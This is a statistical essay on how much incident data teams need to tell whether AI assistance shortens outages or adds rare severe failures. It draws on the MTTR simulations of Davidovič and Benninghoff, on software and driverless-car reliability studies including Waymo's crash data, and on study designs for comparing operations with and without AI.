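Benninghoff assumes a lognormal distribution, based on Davidovič's data, his own experience, and an analogy with losses from security breaches, which the research firm Cyentia found to be close to lognormal. He acknowledges that Davidovič never tested whether another distribution fitted the data better.

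The assumption is also more specific about the tail than its source. Benninghoff set his parameters from Company B's median of 67 minutes and 95th percentile of 528 minutes. Any distribution with the same two values would match equally well, regardless of its shape over the longest 5% of incidents, which are the ones that matter for severe failures.

Hochstein believes that durations follow a power law, but he says in his Surfing Complexity post on MTTR that he has given no evidence for it. His later post on the Cloudflare data offers a reason to expect a heavy tail. As an organisation fixes its routine failures, the remaining ones are increasingly novel, and how long they take to resolve can depend on whether someone who knows the right detail is available. This explanation is plausible, but it is also consistent with a lognormal distribution.

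Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, offers a way around the dispute by measuring how much each additional observation stabilizes an average. His measure, kappa, runs from 0 for a bell curve to 1 for the heaviest tails. A lognormal behaves like a bell curve when its log standard deviation is small, but soon behaves like a power law as that deviation grows. He concludes that whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto makes little practical difference.

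His approximate formula gives the lognormal in the running example a kappa of 0.66 for an average of two incidents. A power law with α = 1.75 has a kappa of 0.65. Averaging a handful of incidents therefore works no better for the lognormal than for a power law with infinite variance. The difference appears only with more incidents, as the lognormal's kappa falls towards 0 and the power law's levels off at 0.25.

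Most teams should conclude only that durations are at least as heavy-tailed as a lognormal, because their records can't support a more specific claim. If a conclusion holds under only one of the two distributions, they should state which one.

### Predicting failures nobody has seen

The choice between a lognormal and a power law greatly changes predictions far beyond the data. In the running example, ten incidents a year last longer than 5.8 hours. An incident affecting 1% of users would have to last 50 days to count as a severe failure. The lognormal predicts one incident that long about every 700,000 years. A power law with α = 1.6, starting from the same ten incidents a year, predicts one about every 500 years.

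Neither number is a usable forecast. A severe failure at this service would almost certainly come from a fault that reaches every user, and incidents that each reach 1% of users don't show how often such faults occur. Tail fitting can only describe how bad familiar kinds of failure may get, so it can't detect a new kind that an AI agent might introduce.

### How averages behave

For MTTR the difference between the distributions is smaller but still matters. Under a lognormal, the standard error of the mean, relative to the mean itself, is

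√(e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ √n

With σ = 1.25 and n = 100 incidents, the relative standard error of the mean is 1.94 ÷ 10, or about 19%. At this service, where the true mean is 153 minutes, a year's MTTR could easily come out at 125 or 180. Halving the error takes four times as many incidents, as with a bell curve.

Under a power law with α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, so the usual standard error doesn't exist. The typical error still shrinks, but more slowly. Among n incidents, the longest tends to grow in proportion to n^(1/α), because the chance of exceeding that length is about 1 in n. Incidents of that size cause most of the error in the total, and dividing by n gives the error in the average:

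typical error ∝ n^(1/α) ÷ n = n^−(1 − 1/α)

When α is 1.6 the exponent is −0.375, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.375), or about 6.3 times as many incidents.

| Distribution of durations | Typical error shrinks as | Incidents needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | n^−0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Power law, α = 1.9 | n^−0.47 | 4.3 times |
| Power law, α = 1.6 | n^−0.375 | 6.3 times |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | n^−0.17 | 64 times |
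| Power law, α = 1.14 | n^−0.12 | about 280 times |
| Power law, α = 1.04 | n^−0.04 | about 67 million times |

At the slopes Ahmad and Dobson measured, averages are moderately less reliable under a power law than under a lognormal. They become useless only as α approaches 1, and the most alarming published results come from values of α near 1.

Taleb's examples include the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. He equates this with a power law with α of about 1.14, and calculates that estimating its average as reliably as a bell curve's takes more than a billion additional observations. He assumes independent observations from one unchanging power law with no upper limit, and measures reliability by the average size of the error because the standard deviation is infinite. His other examples match the precision of 30 observations from a bell curve.

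The figure of a billion observations comes from a shortcut formula that overstates the number needed. Under the same paper's scaling rule, which the table uses, it takes about a million observations to match 30 from a bell curve. A service with 100 incidents a year would still need 10,000 years to collect that many.

More important is that the 80/20 rule doesn't require a power law. A lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.68 also puts 80% of the total in the top 20% of cases, and the average of 1,600 incidents from it has a standard error of 10%. A team that finds an 80/20 split in its downtime therefore shouldn't conclude that it needs a million incidents. (In the running example, the longest fifth account for about 66%.)

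### Twelve months in which nothing changed

In his Surfing Complexity post, Hochstein simulated how a heavy tail affects a monthly MTTR chart. He drew 25 incidents a month from each of two distributions with the same mean, 15 minutes, and plotted the monthly averages. One was a Poisson distribution, whose values cluster around the mean. The other was a zeta distribution, a power law for whole numbers, in which the most common duration is one minute.

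Every incident drawn from the power law came from the same distribution, but the first 12 months seem to show a pattern. MTTR is below 5 minutes for two months and jumps to about 12 in the third. It then improves steadily until the eighth month, stays at or below 5 until the eleventh, and rises sharply in the twelfth. A team that had bought an AI tool in the fourth month would probably have credited it with the improvement.

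The first 11 averages were also all below the true mean of 15 minutes. This is typical of very heavy tails, because rare, enormous incidents raise the long-run mean and most months don't contain one. A short trial of any tool will therefore tend to make operations look better than they are. Hochstein's distribution has a tail index of only 1.04, which makes its tail much heavier than the utilities' slopes imply, so most teams should expect a smaller effect than his chart shows.

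### Davidovič's test of MTTR

Davidovič used real incident durations to study a related question, whether MTTR would show the improvement if a product shortened incidents. He ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random procedure many times and counts the outcomes.

1. Take one company's incidents and split them at random into two equal groups.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if that group had a product that always works.
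3. Calculate the MTTR of each group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and count how often the improvement shows up.

*Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes the results from Davidovič's report and puts the groups at about 50 to 300 incidents each. That matches half of each company's incidents from 2019, which would be about 86 for Company A, 51 for B and 304 for C.

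| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTR got worse, despite the 10% improvement | 38% of simulations | 40% | 20% |
| MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

At Companies A and B, a product that worked every time appeared to make MTTR worse in about two out of five simulations. Company C had several times as many incidents, and the same misleading result appeared in only a fifth of its simulations.

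Davidovič also ran the test without shortening any incidents, comparing the MTTR of two random halves of the same data. He found that in many runs, chance alone made MTTR look far better or far worse. In the running example, if nothing changes between two years of 100 incidents each, MTTR will still fall by 10% or more about a third of the time, and by a quarter or more about one time in seven.

Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies in the VOID. About a third of the time, MTTR was longer for the incidents she had shortened. In another talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, she describes one company with thousands of incidents whose results clustered much closer to the true 10% reduction, although some were still wrong.

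These results don't depend on a power law. A comparison of two groups of 51 incidents drawn from the running example's lognormal would miss a 10% improvement just under 40% of the time, almost exactly as often as with Company B's incidents. Benninghoff and Hochstein can therefore agree that MTTR is a poor way to detect a small improvement, even if they disagree about the tail.

The test also favors MTTR in one respect. With a random split, the two groups differ only in the 10% reduction, whereas a real team compares one year with the next, and its traffic, software and staff change in between. On the other hand, 10% is small compared with the 64% and 75% reductions that AWS's customers reported, and the same noise hides a large change much less often.

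## How much evidence is needed

A team that has adopted AI assistance needs far more data to learn whether severe failures have become more frequent than to learn whether ordinary incidents have become shorter. In the running example, an invented service with 100 incidents a year, about six months of records on each side of the change is enough to detect the effect of a tool that halves every incident's duration. Ruling out enough extra severe failures to cancel that benefit takes about 28 years of operation without one.

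### Shorter incidents

The longest durations dominate MTTR, so it is an inefficient measure even of ordinary incidents. Comparing the logarithms of the durations is better, because a 12-hour incident is then a fairly high value rather than an extreme one. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is close to the median when durations are lognormal.

If AI multiplies every duration by r (0.9 for a 10% cut), the average log duration falls by |ln r| and the spread σ stays the same. We can then calculate n, the number of incidents needed in each group (with and without AI), in four steps.

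1. Each group's average logarithm has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. The team calls the difference significant at the 5% level if it exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. When AI changes nothing, chance alone produces a difference that large in 5% of comparisons.
3. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff.
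4. The true difference must therefore equal (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/n). Setting this equal to the size of ln r and solving for n gives

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / (ln r)²

In the running example, σ is 1.25, so the numerator is 24.5. For a 30% cut, the denominator is (ln 0.7)², or 0.127, so n is 193.

| True cut in every duration | Incidents needed per group | Time per group at 100 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
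| 10% | about 2,200 | 22 years |
| 25% | 297 | 3 years |
| 30% | 193 | just under 2 years |
| 50% | 52 | 6 months |

Benninghoff reached similar numbers by simulation. He drew two groups of durations from the same lognormal distribution, shortened the durations in one group by a fixed percentage, and ran a t-test on the logarithms. He repeated this 10,000 times for each setting and counted how often the test showed a significant improvement.

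| True cut | Incidents per group | Success in Benninghoff's simulations | Success predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% | 37% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% | 98% |

Benninghoff wanted a 95% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, rather than 80%, so he recommends 4,000 incidents per group, which one organisation would need about 80 years to collect. He reports that Davidovič found the geometric mean usable from about 500 incidents. The two probably used different standards. With 500 incidents per group, the geometric mean moves in the right direction about 91% of the time, but the difference is statistically significant only about 27% of the time.

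Statistically significant improvements are also exaggerated when groups are small. With 100 incidents per group, a measured reduction must be at least 29% to be significant, so a tool that cuts durations by 10% reaches significance only when chance roughly triples its apparent effect. In the first of the ten trials that Benninghoff prints, the geometric mean fell from 76.2 minutes to 53.3, a significant reduction of 30%, although the true reduction was 10%. A vendor that publishes only its significant results will therefore overstate its tool's effect, even if it reports each result honestly.

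Detecting a 10% cut by comparing MTTR would take roughly 5,400 incidents per group, about two and a half times as many as comparing logarithms. Comparing logarithms takes fewer incidents because it gives little weight to the longest ones. In the earlier set of ten incidents, if AI halves the nine ordinary ones but lengthens the long one, the geometric mean falls from 34 minutes to 19 even though total downtime rises. A team that compares logarithms therefore needs separate evidence about severe failures.

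### Years without a severe failure

Severe failures are too rare for a team to compare how long they last, so the team has to count them instead. The unit of exposure is the service-year, which is one service observed for one year. Ten services observed for six months each make five service-years.

Assume that severe failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per service-year. The chance of seeing none in T service-years is then

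P(none) = e^(−λT)

A clean record is unlikely if λ is high, so it puts a limit on how high λ can plausibly be. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

Under the rule of three, a team that has seen no severe failures in three service-years can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one per service-year.

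In the running example, the break-even rate is one extra severe failure every 9.4 years, or 0.106 a year, so a clean record has to last

T = 3 / 0.106 ≈ 28 service-years

before it excludes the break-even rate. The bound covers all severe failures, whatever their cause, so it also covers the extra ones that AI might add.

With six months of records before AI and six months with it, the team has about 50 incidents from each period, which is nearly enough to show that durations have halved. But a trial this short provides very little information about severe failures. If none has happened during the six months with AI, the upper bound on their rate is still six a year. Six such failures a year, at 720 full-outage minutes each, would do over 50 times as much harm as the faster repairs prevent. Nobody would expect that many at a service that used to have almost none, but these records can't rule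 it out.

The clean record must be three times as long as the break-even interval, which makes it easy to recalculate under other assumptions. If AI shortens ordinary incidents by only 10%, one extra severe failure in 47 service-years cancels the saving, and the team needs 141 clean service-years. If ordinary incidents reach 5% of users instead of 1%, the break-even interval is 1.9 service-years, and the team needs fewer than six clean service-years.

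If one severe failure occurs, the team needs a total of 45 service-years, rather than 28, to exclude the break-even rate. The total rises to 59 after two failures and 73 after three. Good tools can fail this test. If severe failures happen once in 20 service-years on average, which is less than half the break-even rate, the chance of getting through 28 service-years without one is only 24%.

A team can also accept less confidence. It would need 6.5 clean service-years for 50% confidence and 43 for 99%. The right level depends on the consequences of being wrong, and here the more dangerous mistake is to conclude that an unsafe tool is safe.

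### Comparing two failure rates

The rule of three is of little use to a service that already has severe failures. If they happen at a rate of 0.1 per service-year without AI, and AI changes nothing, the chance of seeing none in 28 service-years is only 6%. The team has to compare the rate with AI against the rate without it.

It can do this by setting aside the total number of severe failures and looking only at how they divide between the two groups. Suppose both groups have the same number of service-years and there are N severe failures altogether. If AI makes no difference, each failure is equally likely to fall in either group, as if someone had tossed a coin. If the rates are λ₀ without AI and λ₁ with it, the chance that a given failure falls in the AI group is

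p = λ₁ / (λ₀ + λ₁)

The number of failures in the AI group follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability p, where p is 2/3 if AI doubles the failure rate and 1/3 if AI halves it. Statisticians call a test based on this distribution a conditional test because it takes N as given.

Suppose all five severe failures on record happened with AI. The chance that five coin tosses all land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which isn't quite significant at the 5% level. For six tosses the chance is 3.1%, which is significant. A team with fewer than six severe failures in total therefore can't get a significant result in this test, however the failures are split.

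For larger numbers, the share of failures in the AI group has a standard error of ½/√N if nothing has changed, and √(p(1 − p))/√N if AI has changed the rate. The same reasoning as before, with a cutoff for significance and a margin for power, gives

N = [(½z₁ + z₂√(p(1 − p))) / (p − ½)]²

For a doubling,

N = [(0.98 + 0.84 × 0.471) / 0.167]² ≈ 68

The two groups together average 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 severe failures per year of observing both, so observing 68 failures takes 68 / 0.3, or about 227 service-years in each group. On average, about 45 would happen with AI and 23 without. Detecting a halving takes the same number of failures but 455 service-years per group, because failures are less frequent with a safer tool.

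| True change in severe failures, from 0.1 a year | Severe failures needed, both groups | Service-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 9 | 8 |
| Five times as many | 15 | 25 |
| Twice as many | 68 | 227 |
| Half as many again | 194 | 775 |
| Half as many | 68 | 455 |

(These are approximations. An exact binomial test needs a few more failures in some rows.)

The table shows that a large increase in severe failures is easier to detect than a moderate one. If an agent made severe failures ten times as frequent, a company could probably detect it within a year by comparing eight services with AI to eight without. Hardly any single company could detect a doubling, even though it would add 0.1 severe failures a year, which is almost enough to cancel the benefit of faster repairs.

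Finding no significant difference doesn't show that AI is safe, because with so few failures a team would rarely detect a difference even if there were one. The team can instead set a limit in advance, such as a doubling of the rate of severe failures, and test whether the data rule out an increase that large. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Ruling out a doubling takes about 105 service-years per group if AI actually halves the rate, and about 326 if AI has no effect. A non-inferiority test therefore needs less data only when the tool is considerably better than the limit.

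### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before AI. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of the American space agency NASA considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test one. The requirement implies a mean time between failures of about 10¹⁰ hours. If n copies run at once, the expected time until the first failure is

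10¹⁰ hours / n

Testers would need 1,141,550 years to see one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. One failure is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

Developers hoped to shorten this testing with reliability-growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improved as people removed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which the test program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage and on 0.08% at the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. The model reduced the testing time, but finding the last bug alone would still take about 340,000 years because it would appear so rarely.

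Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why testing gives diminishing returns. Developers find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves many faults that each appear very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. In another example, the total testing time was at one point 22 times the program's current mean time to failure, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times.

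A web service has a far easier target than an aircraft. Its break-even rate of 0.106 failures a year, or one in about 82,000 hours, is roughly a hundred thousand times higher than Butler and Finelli's limit. Their argument still applies, because rarer failures take more hours of operation to measure, and a team with one service and two years of records has only about 17,500 hours.

### Driverless cars

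Driving gives a closer parallel, because people already do the job and have a known failure rate. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. For a clean record they used

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of completing one mile without a death. At 95% confidence this gives 275 million miles, the same answer as the rule of three:

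3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To show with 80% power that the cars' fatality rate was 20% lower than human drivers', the same fleet would have to drive over 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years and involve about 99 deaths. When the report came out, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

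That fleet became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so it added about 50 million miles in a quarter, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would drive in a year.

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts come from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

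| Severity of crash | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category, because it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. This fits Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would barely be significant. (That rate also covers freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes, so it is only a rough guide.)

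Serious crashes were just as hard to measure at first. They became measurable because the fleet kept driving, and because a 95% reduction takes far less data to detect than the 20% improvement Kalra and Paddock assumed. A software team can likewise expect to get evidence about ordinary incidents first and about the worst outages last, if at all.

The categories in the table are cumulative, so "serious injury or death" includes both. Waymo explains that if a system's crashes mostly killed people, counting serious injuries alone would make it look much safer than it is. Similarly, a team that counts only incidents of between 100 and 720 full-outage minutes could record an improvement because some incidents had grown beyond 720 and were no longer counted. Counting all incidents above each threshold avoids this problem.

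Independent researchers found a similar overall result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded American institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more crashes. A small sample can also make a system look safer than it is. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

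Waymo also has an advantage over most software teams. Human drivers cover billions of miles a year in the same cities, so the crash rate without automation is known quite precisely, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own count. If industry data showed that a service had exactly 0.1 severe failures a year without AI, a team could detect a doubling with about 99 service-years of AI use, instead of 227 with AI and another 227 without. No such industry data exist yet. IIHS found the same gap for other driverless-car companies, which have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

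### Evidence about software that has changed

Twenty-eight clean service-years are good evidence only if the tool stays roughly the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much this could increase the risk. They think the repaired program's behaviour can justify confidence in it only after it has run for a long time with no failure from the change.

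An AI vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. If it does so every three months, each service contributes a quarter of a service-year per version, so collecting 28 service-years on one version would take 113 services. Most teams will have to combine data from several versions, which assumes that a new version isn't much worse than the last. Waymo also pools all its driverless miles, because dividing them by software release would leave too little data for each, and it assesses every new release separately before deploying it.

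The baseline can also change during the measurement. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. Kalra and Paddock therefore warn that a comparison with one year's drivers may not hold for later years. A service's reliability can change much faster.

### Pooling organisations

Combining data from many organisations could provide more evidence. Eighty organisations with 100 incidents a year each could supply Benninghoff's two groups of 4,000 incidents in one year, and 28 similar services could accumulate 28 service-years in the same time.

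For durations, the main difficulty is that organisations differ. Benninghoff's calculation treats 40 organisations with the improvement and 40 without as if all their incidents came from the same distribution, apart from the improvement itself. In practice, some organisations have longer incidents because of their systems, staff or definitions. If such differences account for a share ρ of the variation in log durations, and each organisation supplies m incidents, the useful sample size shrinks to

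n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Even if the correlation between incidents within an organisation (ρ) is only 5%, 4,000 incidents from 40 organisations provide about as much information as 670 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a 10% cut falls from 96% to about 34%. The team can avoid much of this drop by collecting incidents from before and after each organisation adopted AI, so that lasting differences between organisations cancel out.

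For severe failures, the more serious danger is a shared AI model. Suppose 28 services each have extra severe failures at the break-even rate of 0.106 a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in a year is 95%. But if all 28 services use the same model, and these extra failures happen only when it makes the same mistake in every service, they occur together about once in 9.4 years, and the chance of seeing them in a given year is 10%.

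Each service fails equally often in both cases, but when the services share a model, 28 service-years provide only one year of evidence about that model. If that year passes without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on shared failures at three a year, rather than 0.106. Adding data from thousands more of the same vendor's customers from the same year wouldn't lower the bound.

Littlewood and Strigini cite the long good record of the American Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

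Including services that use different models helps, though less than the number of models suggests. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program could compensate for mistakes in another. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A fault with misleading symptoms could likewise cause several AI models to fail at once, even if they came from different companies.

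A pool also needs data from years without incidents, which AI incident databases leave out. Every participant should report all of its service-years, along with which model it used and when.

### Extrapolating from smaller failures

Moderately large incidents are more common than severe ones, so a team could try to use them to estimate the risk of severe ones. Extreme-value statistics does this by fitting a curve to the largest observations and extending it beyond them. The estimate depends heavily on the curve, as the earlier tail fitting showed, but this method needs much less data if AI affects all large incidents equally.

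Suppose a service has one incident a year that causes at least 72 full-outage minutes, a tenth of the severe threshold. If its tail index is 1, incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, so severe failures happen 0.1 times a year. Detecting a doubling in the rate of these smaller incidents takes the same 68 events, but they happen ten times as often, so the team needs 23 service-years per group instead of 227.

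Extrapolating from smaller incidents to larger ones works only if both have the same causes. Suppose AI halves the 72-minute incidents to one every two years, but an AI agent with permission to change the system adds a new kind of 12-hour outage every five years. Extrapolation predicts 0.05 severe failures a year, half the earlier rate, but the actual rate is 0.25, two and a half times the earlier rate. The new outages alone add 144 full-outage minutes a year, nearly twice what halving every ordinary incident saves in the running example.

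More data on the smaller incidents will make the prediction more precise but won't correct this error, because the prediction is about the wrong failures. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about reliability-growth models, which predict well only when the failures observed resemble the ones to be predicted.

Automation can reduce some kinds of failure much more than others. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore rose from about 17% of all injury crashes to about 48%, even though they became less frequent. Applying the intersection result to all injury crashes would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

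A team can look for such shifts directly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated driving systems and human drivers. The comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish any, but it can't show whether crashes became more or less frequent. A software team could sort its incidents by cause in the same way. If agents' own actions start to appear as a cause of moderately large incidents, the team should stop extrapolating from records that predate the agents. Even if they don't appear, a new kind of severe failure is still possible, because such a failure may have no smaller version.

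### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics lets a team start with what it already believes about an AI tool, called a prior, and update that belief with data. This seems well suited to rare failures, for which data are scarce, but with so little data the prior can determine the result.

Suppose an observer's belief about the rate of severe failures with AI follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b per service-year. After T clean service-years, the belief is still exponential but its mean falls to 1/(b + T). The chance that the rate exceeds the break-even rate is then

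e^(−0.106 × (b + T))

The prior therefore has exactly the same effect as adding b unobserved clean service-years to the data. The table shows three observers who start with different priors and see the same data.

| Severe failures the observer expects at the start | Chance that the rate exceeds break-even, before any data | After 2 clean service-years | After 28 clean service-years |
|---|---|---|---|
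| One in 50 years | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| One in 10 years | 35% | 28% | 2% |
| One in 2 years | 81% | 65% | 4% |

Two years of data barely change the three observers' views. The optimist was already convinced before the trial began, and the sceptic still thinks the tool probably does more harm than good. After 28 years they all agree that the rate is probably below break-even, but by then they could have reached the same conclusion using the rule of three, without a prior.

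Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who starts from complete ignorance. Their formula for that person's chance of getting through a further time t without a failure, after a clean period of t₀, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After two clean service-years, the chance of getting through two more is 50%. The chance of getting through the next 9.4, the break-even interval, is only 18%. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure essentially has to believe that figure before the test starts.

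They don't object to strong priors as such, but they want evidence for them. One possible source is experience with similar systems. If n earlier projects all met their reliability target, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that the next one will also meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successful deployments of AI agents, the formula gives the eleventh an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting the target and an 8% chance of missing it. The formula assumes that the eleventh deployment resembles the other ten, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

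A team that uses a prior should therefore publish it with the result and repeat the calculation with a sceptic's prior. If the two answers differ, as they do after two years in the table, the team's conclusion comes mainly from its prior. Tests with deliberately created failures can provide a better basis for a prior, because they show what an agent does in situations that ordinary operation may not produce for decades.

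## Comparing operations with and without AI assistance

More data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from an unfair comparison. If engineers use an AI tool only on easy incidents, those incidents will be shorter than the others even if the tool doesn't help, and collecting ten years of records won't fix this. A team therefore has to decide which AI-assisted and unassisted incidents to compare. The common study designs differ in how well they isolate the tool's effect, and most provide little information about severe failures.

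### Before and after

The simplest design compares a service before and after it adopts AI, but other things change at the same time. A new release process, two extra engineers or a quiet season will look like an effect of the tool. Teams also tend to buy tools after a bad stretch, which is usually followed by an ordinary one even if the team buys nothing. This is called regression to the mean. Heavy tails make it worse because a single very long incident can account for the whole bad stretch.

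*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that assisted a team of eight on-call engineers at AWS. It read each new ticket, consulted the team's runbooks (written repair procedures) and posted an assessment. After eight weeks, it also began reviewing each closed ticket and suggesting improvements to the runbooks. The agent was active on all 232 tickets in the 17-week study, so there is no period without AI to compare with.

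D'Antonio and Xie report that MTTR fell after the third week, and they list faster resolution as one of the system's benefits. But tickets opened by alarms took an average of 12.9 days to resolve in the third week, the longest of the 17 weeks, so almost any later result would have looked like an improvement. Adding up their weekly figures gives a different result.

| | Tickets | Total days open | MTTR |
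|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tickets, first 8 weeks | 68 | 286 | 4.2 days |
| Alarm tickets, last 9 weeks | 135 | 631 | 4.7 days |
| Customer tickets, first 8 weeks | 9 | 70 | 7.8 days |
| Customer tickets, last 9 weeks | 20 | 191 | 9.6 days |

MTTR rose for both kinds of ticket, but this doesn't show that the agent made things worse, because the third week alone accounted for half of the first 286 days and one later week accounted for 229 of the 631. D'Antonio and Xie say that an uncontrolled study would have to run much longer to establish the impact.

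A longer baseline helps, but the commonly advised length is too short for comparing incidents. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) gives 8 to 12 weeks as a typical baseline, or two to three release cycles if that is longer. The service in the running example would have 15 to 23 incidents in 8 to 12 weeks, but detecting even a halving of every incident's duration would require 52 in each period.

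### When responders choose the cases

A team can avoid seasonal differences by comparing incidents from the same period with and without AI assistance. However, the comparison may be biased if responders decide when to use the tool.

Suppose the earlier service, with 80 incidents of 20 minutes and 20 of 400 minutes, tries a tool that does not affect incident length. Engineers use it on 70 of the short incidents and 5 of the long ones, because they prefer to handle the hard faults themselves. The incidents with the tool average 45 minutes and the others average 248, so the tool appears to cut MTTR by 82%.

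Selection can also make a tool look less effective than it is. If engineers use it only after an hour of failed attempts, every AI-assisted incident will have lasted at least an hour.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest field comparisons so far, describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta and leaves the repair to people. The researchers analysed several thousand incidents and classified one as assisted if its record showed a call to the agent. Where Meta's experts had written diagnostic procedures for the agent, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower in assisted incidents (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). Without such procedures, it was 0 to 10% lower.

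The narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that assisted incidents were easier. Ghosh and colleagues don't claim a causal effect, and they say that differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing or monitoring may have contributed. They interpret the gap between 52% and 0 to 10% as a sign that the written procedures matter. That is plausible, but a group whose experts find time to write procedures may well be improving in other ways too.

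Diviner's accuracy also varies with the kind of fault. It identified the exact cause in 55% of the incidents involving infrastructure, hardware and networks, but in 25% of those caused by experiments on live users. If responders learn which faults it diagnoses well and use it mainly for those, the assisted group will consist mostly of faults that show clearly in the monitoring data.

A team can remove much of this bias by comparing all incidents in which the tool was available with all those in which it wasn't, whether or not anyone used it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of having the tool available, which is what the company is paying for.

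### Adopters and non-adopters

Another approach compares organisations that adopt AI with similar ones that don't, over the same months. The two groups will differ from the start, so researchers look at how much each one changed:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters of AI assistance with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose the geometric mean of incident durations falls from 80 minutes to 48 among adopters, a 40% cut, and from 70 to 56 among non-adopters, a 20% cut. Subtracting the changes in log duration is equivalent to dividing the ratios, 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the estimated effect of AI is a 25% cut. This estimate assumes that adopters would also have improved by 20% without AI. Researchers can check whether durations in the two groups moved together before adoption,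 but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI.

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used this method on customers of their employer, Microsoft. They compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for analysts who investigate suspected attacks, with 88 that did not. The study covers 95,522 security incidents, which are groups of related alerts that may point to an attack. Many incidents turn out to be harmless, so closing one sooner doesn't necessarily mean a service is restored sooner.

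The researchers analysed the logarithm of each incident's time to resolution. In the first month after adoption, the adopters did slightly worse than the comparison group. In the third month their times were 30.13% shorter, with a p-value of 0.0487, just inside the usual 5% limit. The standard error is 0.1806. If it belongs to the log coefficient, which fits the p-value, the 95% confidence interval follows in two steps:

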